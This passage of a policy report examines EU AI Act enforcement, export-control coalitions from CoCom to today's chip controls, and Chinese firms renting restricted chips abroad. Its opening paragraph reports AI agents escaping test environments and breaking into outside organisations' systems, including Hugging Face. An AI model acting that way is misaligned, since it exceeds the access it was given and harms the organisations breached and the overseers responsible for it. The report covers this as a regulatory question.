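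Events before release are the harder case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that should have been simulations. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

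Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The companies can point to the exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accepted that view, a company that wanted to sell in Europe would have to answer to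 the Commission for some of what happened in its California laboratories. Otherwise, the EU's power would begin only when a model went on sale.

The Commission can also reach developers through companies that have more to lose in Europe. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. On the same day the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

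### When to comply, make an EU version or leave

Suppose a developer has €10 billion a year in EU revenue and a 30% profit margin, so leaving the EU would cost it €3 billion a year in profit. It could respond to an EU rule by following it worldwide, making a separate version for the EU, or leaving. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice under three rules, in billions of euros, using assumed costs for the EU version.

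| Rule | Follow it worldwide | Make an EU version | Leave the EU | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest testing and reporting duties | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | Follow it worldwide |
| Redesign that the firm can confine to Europe | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | Make an EU version |
| Redesign that the firm can hardly confine | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | Leave |

Only the modest rule produces a Brussels effect. If a firm confines the redesign to Europe, only Europeans get the protection, which is an example of the fragmentation that Lancieri weighs against arbitrage. The result also depends on whether the cost recurs. If the worldwide redesign had a one-time cost of €4 billion, sixteen months of European profit would pay for it, and a firm that planned to stay longer than that would rather redesign than leave.

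The margin should count only the costs that a firm would save by leaving. Training costs the same whether or not Europeans use the model, so a developer that is unprofitable overall could still lose a lot of money by giving up its European sales.

A firm might also ignore the rule and risk the fine. A 3% fine on worldwide sales of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion. That is less than any of the choices in the table's last two rows would cost, so a yearly fine alone would not persuade the firm to redesign anything. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market is a stronger threat, because the firm would lose its €3 billion of profit as well as paying the fine.

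Several markets acting together can enforce a more expensive rule. If countries that bought another €5 billion of the firm's services adopted the same rule, leaving the whole group of markets would cost the firm €4.5 billion a year. The firm in the last row would then stay, and it would make one separate version for the group if that version still cost €3.5 billion.

The EU also loses when a firm leaves its market, and how much depends on which developers remain. If several offer models of similar quality, customers can switch, and the firm that left loses its sales to competitors. If only one or two developers offer the best models, European companies may have to use weaker models than their competitors abroad.

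A hard cap on training would be worse for a leading developer than anything listed in the table, because the firm could lose its lead in every market at once. European sales alone would probably not make up for that loss. Europe could add to the pressure on the firm, but the firm's home government would still have to accept the cap.

### What developers have done

In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter and objected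 to the copyright terms. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers.

The signatures are only modest evidence of Europe's influence. A company that signs gets a simpler way to prove that it meets duties it already has, so signing adds little to its obligations. Meta refused to sign, but it remained subject to the Act and went on selling in Europe.

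Products withheld from the EU are better evidence, because the companies gave up sales or users. OpenAI kept its video generator Sora out of the EU from its launch in December 2024 until February 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, bars companies based in the EU and individuals who live there from using the models, but not from using products that others have built with them. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, but initially left out the EU. That September, Apple held back live translation through its earphones in the EU and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

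Most of these were delays of weeks or months, which suggests that the companies wanted the market and needed time to adapt. The delays also show that a developer can easily treat Europe separately when a rule concerns a product or feature. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because several of the disputes concerned competition or privacy law, and companies may blame regulation for delays that also have other causes.

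Meta's licence is the exception, because it bars European developers from using a whole family of models. This can reduce Meta's legal exposure, but Meta cannot keep published weights out of Europe.

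## How have coalitions of exporting countries held together or failed?

The EU's power over foreign developers comes from its customers. Countries that make AI chips, or the machines that produce them, have power because they can refuse to sell. A refusal works only if nobody else sells the same product, so supplier countries usually have to act together.

### Why one willing seller is enough

Suppose three countries each have one company that makes a certain machine. Each company sells ten machines a year, at a profit of €20 million each, to a country that the three governments want to hold back. The table shows yearly profits, in millions of euros, if the governments agree on a ban but one lets its company keep selling, and that company can fill every order.

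| What the suppliers do | Machines the target gets | Profit of the first supplier | Profit of each other supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sell | 30 | 200 | 200 |
| All three refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first sells, the others refuse | 30 | 600 | 0 |
| The first sells, and the others start again | 30 | 200 | 200 |

The target gets all its machines even if only one country sells, so the ban is only as strong as the least willing government.

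Suppose each government values a complete ban at €300 million a year and counts its company's profit as its own gain. If one government expects the others to start selling again, defecting would earn it only €200 million, so it keeps the ban. If it expects them to keep refusing to sell, defecting would earn it €600 million, so it sells. In the second case, the ban is internally stable only if a defector would face a penalty of more than €300 million.

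In November 1962, the United States tried to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe by getting its allies to stop exporting large steel pipe. West Germany made its companies cancel existing deals, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

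### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949 to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members came to include Japan and most of NATO. CoCom was based on a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, so members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools, and each member enforced them through its own laws.

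CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item, but any member could also block a new restriction. The United States took the 1962 pipe embargo to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree to it in CoCom.

CoCom members rarely vetoed each other's sales. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. But the United States also made 419 of the requests, partly because it led the world in computers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, European officials thought the United States was hypocritical to lecture them about vigilance while requesting so many exceptions itself.

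American aid initially held CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that exported restricted goods, but never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost four more decades, so its members must have had other reasons to stay. West German, French and Japanese officials said in 1979 that they would control exports of military technology even without CoCom.

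Experts disagree about how well CoCom worked. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite a US Defense Department official's estimate that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both estimates come from the department that pressed for strict controls. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted but that its planned economy was bad at spreading and improving it. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom essentially worked, despite constant complaints about enforcement.

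### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In 1980 the Soviet Union was looking for machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement, but in 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million.

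Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both got export approval by lying. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the first machines had only two independent axes, and it disguised the later ones as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that the controls it supplied were for less sophisticated equipment. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

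Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom rules. Its own refusal no longer kept the technology from the Soviet Union and only cost the company sales.

There are two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading company that had arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. Both may be true. Officials did not always welcome the evidence. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, one senior Defense Department official at first insisted that Kongsberg had done nothing wrong.

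CoCom could not punish anyone, so the companies' own governments acted first. Norway shut down the Kongsberg trading company, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales. The two Soviet contracts together were worth $28.1 million. If Toshiba Machine had foreseen a $100 million penalty, the deals would have made sense only if it thought its chance of getting caught was below about 28%.

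Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress passed a trade act that sanctioned Toshiba and the Norwegian companies. According to the Japanese company Timewell, the sanctions barred US agencies from buying from these companies for three years and banned imports from Toshiba Machine for the same period. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) explains that Congress weakened the sanctions because the American military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. For future violations, the act let the government ban imports from a foreign company and sue it for the cost of restoring American military readiness.

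Estimates of the damage from the sale range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and even at the time people disputed whether the machines had made the submarines quieter.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom disbanded in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They maintain a common list of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and they exchange information about exports. Unlike CoCom, Wassenaar does not name a target, and each member decides whether to allow a sale without being subject to a veto by the others.

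Members still need a consensus to change the list, and Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates. SIA (2022), the American chip industry's association, told the US government that the laws of most US allies require export licences mainly for items on such multilateral lists. An ally that wants to restrict a new kind of chip-making machine that isn't on the list may therefore have to change its own law first.

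### The foreign direct product rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China without waiting for its allies. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (Allen and Benson, 2023) calls this a major diplomatic gamble. If Dutch and Japanese companies had taken over the lost American sales, China would have got much of the equipment anyway.

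Washington could put pressure on those companies with the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make abroad. It works in four steps:

1. A foreign company makes a product outside the United States, such as a chip in Taiwan.
2. American officials ask whether the product comes directly from American technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does. For advanced chips the answer is nearly always yes, because almost every chip factory uses some American tools or design software.
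3. They check whether the rule covers this type of product and this destination or buyer.
4. If it does, the foreign company needs an American licence, even if the product never passes through the United States. A company that sells without one risks fines and the loss of American technology.

A related rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. It normally exempts products with only a small share of such parts, but in October 2023 the United States set the minimum at zero for advanced lithography equipment. In December 2024 it also widened the foreign direct product rule. Under one research firm's interpretation, a single American chip in the equipment can be enough to give the United States jurisdiction.

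The rule lets the United States restrict other suppliers without their governments' consent, but only while those suppliers need American inputs. Foreign companies can respond by redesigning their products to avoid American parts. Lind and Mastanduno blame similar restrictions on satellite technology for a fall in American companies' share of the world market from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, although foreign competition may also have contributed.

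### How the Netherlands and Japan aligned

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports of advanced chip-making equipment, and their licensing rules took effect that summer and autumn. Japan avoided naming China in its rules to keep from angering a large trading partner.

A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with America's extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background". This is one anonymous American's account, but the United States later made the threat explicit by warning its allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, kept giving China access to advanced technology. Japan also had its own reasons to cooperate, including a territorial dispute with China, whereas the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese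 military threat.

Alignment also had a practical benefit. When the United States widened its rule in December 2024, it exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands because both already had their own controls. Their companies could deal with their home governments instead of applying to Washington for licences.

The controls still had several gaps in 2025. The three governments had acted at different times, so Chinese companies bought large numbers of machines before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used older lithography machines to make chips it could not otherwise have made, though many were defective. ASML's contracts included maintenance, and the Trump administration was still negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop companies from servicing machines already in China. South Korean companies followed the American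 rules, but South Korea had no equivalent controls, and no ally had anything like the foreign direct product rule.

The United States deliberately left some gaps. It had given Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to send restricted equipment to their factories in China, which kept the allies' cooperation but weakened the ban somewhat. American regulators were still closing other gaps in late 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access also made it harder for foreign chip factories to treat an unapproved designer's chips as unrestricted. The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass them on.

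### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. A listed company could often avoid this requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the 50% includes indirect ownership and the combined stakes of several listed owners.

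China responded in October by putting more rare earths on its control list. For the first time, it also claimed authority over products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with American technology. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), and American weapons makers depend on them. Tan notes that China was also responding to high American tariffs.

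After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, their governments suspended both measures for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this as an exchange of one suspension for the other. In September 2026 they agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), and each government formally extended its suspension on 9 November.

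Both suspensions still stood at the start of December 2026, but neither government had repealed its measure. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) leaves the text of the American rule unchanged, so the rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. China also kept some controls in force throughout. Its exporters still need licences for seven other rare earths restricted in April 2025, including two critical for high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

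Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has separately suspended, until 27 January 2027, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond.

A country targeted by export controls can split the coalition imposing them by bargaining with the coalition's leader, if it controls something the coalition needs. The United States shelved the affiliates rule in a deal with China rather than jointly with its allies. In August 2025 it also let companies resume selling Nvidia's H20 chip and chip-design software to China, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. An ally that has given up sales to China at Washington's request may reasonably wonder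 whether Washington will trade away the next restriction too.

A country targeted by a coalition can also treat its members differently. China's ban on gallium and germanium applied only to the United States, so other members could keep buying if they stayed on good terms with Beijing. China has warned South Korea not to let its companies supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese rare earths. So far this pressure has drawn clearer concessions from the United States than from its allies.

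### When allied suppliers align

Allies cooperate more when they see the same danger. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 170 by August 1954, after the fighting stopped. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

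But allies with a common enemy still disagreed on some measures. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts. These governments accepted controls on military technology but saw the pipeline as ordinary trade.

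Compensation helped in CoCom's early years, when American aid was worth several times as much as the trade at stake. It would be much more expensive now, because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas trade with the Soviet Union and its allies was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. The United States has instead compensated some allies with waivers, which cost it little money but let some restricted equipment through.

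Coercion has worked when the United States had strong leverage over a particular ally. It worked on West Germany in 1962 and apparently on the Netherlands in 2023, but failed with Britain in 1962 and with much of Western Europe in 1982. The Dutch case suggests that coercion works best when few companies make the product and they cannot easily replace its American parts.

ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so a ban on exporting them can hold as long as the Dutch government maintains it. The ban would become ineffective if China learned to build its own, and Huawei has set up a research centre with about 30,000 employees to develop lithography machines.

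## What happened when Chinese firms rented restricted chips abroad?

INF Tech could rent chips in Jakarta because American export controls restricted chip sales but did not clearly cover rentals. The United States took three years to write an explicit licensing rule for such rentals.

In October 2023 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could no longer buy them without one. But as National Law Review explains, the rule did not specify whether chips that a Malaysian company owned and kept in Malaysia were "for" the Chinese customers who rented them. BIS's general advice on cloud computing suggested that they were not. That advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), put computing services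 outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

### How the rentals worked

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described one case. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives per person, each drive holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it home.

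Much larger companies were doing the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, mostly under leases with non-Chinese owners. The practice had grown since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The companies did not disclose how many chips they used. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review, but American cloud companies and local customers use some of those chips.

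Press reports give the sizes of two deals. In one, Nvidia supplied chips to Aivres, an American server maker, which sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat. INF Tech then rented all 2,304 chips. Inspur, a Chinese group under American export restrictions, reportedly owned about a third of Aivres, which is below the 50% threshold in the suspended affiliates rule.

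Tencent's deal was more than six times as large. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection, for $1.2 billion. That is $80,000 a chip, though the price also has to cover the servers, the building and the electricity. Even a close American ally can therefore host this kind of arbitrage without trying to attract it, if its rules don't cover rentals.

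### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where chips accumulated by issuing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. As Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive ones could expect refusal.

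A buyer outside the exempt countries could still receive up to 26.9 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, each year without a licence. That was about 1,700 H100 chips. Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

The caps would have made rentals scarcer, because they limited how many chips Malaysia or Indonesia could hold, regardless of who used them. The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights, which covered only the most advanced closed models.

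But the caps would have restricted dozens of countries to hold back a few. Industry and foreign partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, although it had no replacement ready.

This decision also raised doubts about the ban on purchases by Chinese subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule had moved the ban to a different section of the regulations, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that exporters asked BIS whether it still applied. On 31 May 2026, a year later, BIS confirmed that it did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

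### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend that power to the remote use of controlled items over a network. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but neither had become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

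BIS had asked for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. It then issued a rule on remote access although the bill had not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

### The interim final rule of November 2026

Reports date the rule differently because they refer to different steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it. In the announcement, BIS also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

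The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), there are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

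The headquarters test is hard to apply to a start-up that has moved to Singapore and has Chinese shareholders but no Chinese parent, such as Manus once was. The rule expects data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but according to most law firms' summaries, the licence requirement itself depends on where a company is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets the requirement as also covering companies that Chinese individuals or firms own or control.

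The requirement still applies when a covered company goes through an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also counts customers that train or supply models for covered companies. If a Singaporean start-up rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for Tencent, that computing power would count towards the threshold.

#### The threshold in chips

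TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the B200 at 4,500 trillion, so their TPPs are 15,832 and 36,000. National Law Review uses the same two ratings in its estimates.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
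| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

If INF Tech's chips match the B200, they total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold.

By a rough estimate, a company renting exactly 12 million TPP would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, assuming it uses 16-bit arithmetic and gets 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Tencent's chips could do that in about nine days. A company at the 12 million TPP threshold could therefore still run experiments, fine-tune models and run finished ones, but training a frontier model from scratch would be very slow.

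A company might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centers. Splitting a single training run among them should not help, because the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work, even if the link is only digital. It would be harder to catch a company that ran separate jobs at each site. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips, and under the rule's wording it might not need a licence for any of them.

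#### Existing data centres and exemptions

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts renting that much computing power to covered companies. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case.

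Data centres do not need a licence to provide computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The exemption helps online retailers and social media companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which rely heavily on these systems. It does not cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter has to report its use. But a data centre's operator could find it hard to tell whether a customer is using the chips only for recommendations.

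The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported. According to National Law Review, the text doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, so Chinese companies may now find it easier to rent in Virginia than in Jakarta. The US government can inspect and regulate a data centre in Virginia directly, though.

#### The five countries

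A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, except those to certain approved companies.

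The exemption for American companies does not cover rentals. Oracle, for instance, could send chips to its own data centre on Batam without a country licence, but it would need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Japan is not one of the five countries, so only the rental requirement affects Tencent's deal there.

The rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

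#### Rentals before the rule

BIS bases its claim that its 2023 rule already covered rentals on the words "for an entity". In its view, chips in a data centre were "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A foreign data centre that relied on BIS's earlier advice now has to decide whether to report conduct that the advice suggested was lawful.

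Even if that interpretation holds, it came too late to affect the models that Chinese companies had already trained. The earlier calculation of when evasion pays assumed that a state extends its rule immediately or not at all. If the extension can come later, a firm gains by moving when m < (1 − p(1 − d))c, where c is the cost of complying, m is the cost of moving, p is the chance of an extension and d is the share of the project finished before it. If complying costs $100 million, moving costs $40 million and the firm is certain that an extension will come halfway through, moving still saves it $10 million. Three years is long enough to train several generations of models, so even a developer that expected the November rule had good reason to rent.

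### Lawful rental, hidden ownership and smuggling

Whether an arrangement is lawful depends on who bought the chips, where they are and how much of their power a covered company uses.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese group's foreign subsidiary buys the chips | Needed a licence from 2023, with some doubt between May 2025 and May 2026 | Needs a licence |
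| A Chinese company rents most of a foreign data centre | Lawful according to many lawyers; BIS now disagrees | Needs a licence |
| It rents a smaller share, but more than 12 million TPP | Generally considered lawful | Needs a licence, except for recommender systems |
| It rents a smaller share and stays under the threshold | Generally considered lawful | Needs no licence for the rental |
| Someone ships the chips to China using false papers | Smuggling | Smuggling |

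Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell lawful chip rental from evasion of export controls. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police confirmed they were also investigating. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had gone missing from Megaspeed's sites.

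Nvidia's answer is most relevant to the suspicion that Megaspeed shipped chips to China. It does not settle whether a Chinese company secretly controlled Megaspeed. If one did, the original sales may have needed a licence even if every chip stayed in place. If Megaspeed was independent and rented chips to Chinese customers, much of its business may have been lawful at the time. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which would restrict its purchases without the government having to prove diversion in court.

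Rental may have reduced smuggling while renting was easy. National Law Review suggests that companies had little reason to divert chips they could apparently use legally from China. If rental did reduce smuggling, the November rule could send some customers back to smugglers. Smugglers can provide chips that no rental provider can switch off, but probably not a regular supply of new racks with maintenance.

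### What host countries want

Data centres bring host countries investment, tax revenue and a large customer for electricity. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much power and land, and much of the construction moved to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia. In 2024 ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub in Malaysia. Hosts also hope that local companies will gain skills and easier access to chips. But data centres need few permanent staff and compete with residents for power and water.

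Host governments had no strong interest of their own in restricting rentals. A Malaysian data center operator earns the same rent from a customer in Shanghai as from one in California. Malaysia also has little reason to feel threatened, as the United States does, if Chinese companies use the chips to catch up with American companies.

Washington has tried to give host countries a reason to stop evasion. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate it could face import restrictions, further chip licensing and a worse status under American export law. The United States imported about $50 billion of goods from Malaysia in 2024, far more than ByteDance planned to invest there, so Malaysia would lose more than it gained by openly defying the rule. But "tolerating evasion" is vague, and a host may reasonably think it can do just enough to avoid punishment. China is also the largest trading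 partner of both Malaysia and Singapore, which gives them a reason not to single out Chinese customers.

Their measures so far fit that position. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. This helps against smuggling but not against rental, because rented chips stay in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a data centre had imported 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 2,000, officials would have reason to ask where the rest had gone. They could not learn from either figure who was renting the chips.

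Singapore's enforcement has focused on deception. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. The government has said it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but won't let businesses use Singapore to get around them dishonestly. An openly declared rental to a Chinese company involves no such deception.

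The new licensing requirement could also shift much of the ownership of Malaysia's data centres to American companies, because a Malaysian operator needs a licence for its chips and an American competitor operating there does not. The data centres might stay in Malaysia, but a government that wants its own cloud industry would probably object to the change in ownership.

Host countries have less power to resist than the exporters in CoCom had. An exporter willing to sell could undermine the embargo alone because it made the goods itself, whereas a host has to get its chips from Nvidia or a few other American designers. Washington can therefore cut off a host without persuading the others to help. Washington's advantage would shrink if Chinese companies could export competitive chips in large numbers.

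There is little evidence yet of how Chinese renters will adapt, since existing data centres have until February to get licences. Tom's Hardware has reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot looked at data centres in Europe. Moving there would avoid the five-country requirement but not the rental requirement, which applies to foreign data centres everywhere. Sellers are reportedly refusing to supply any data centre with Chinese customers, which may be a bigger obstacle because it affects even rentals below the threshold.

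### Should governments control cloud access?

The main argument for controls on rentals is that a model trained on rented chips can be as good as one trained on chips the developer owns. A ban on sales alone mostly raises the developer's costs. BIS also warns that models trained this way could support weapons design, espionage and cyberattacks. A company could train a general model abroad, bring the weights home and let the army adapt it there. This answers the objection that an army is unlikely to send secret data to a data centre in Jakarta.

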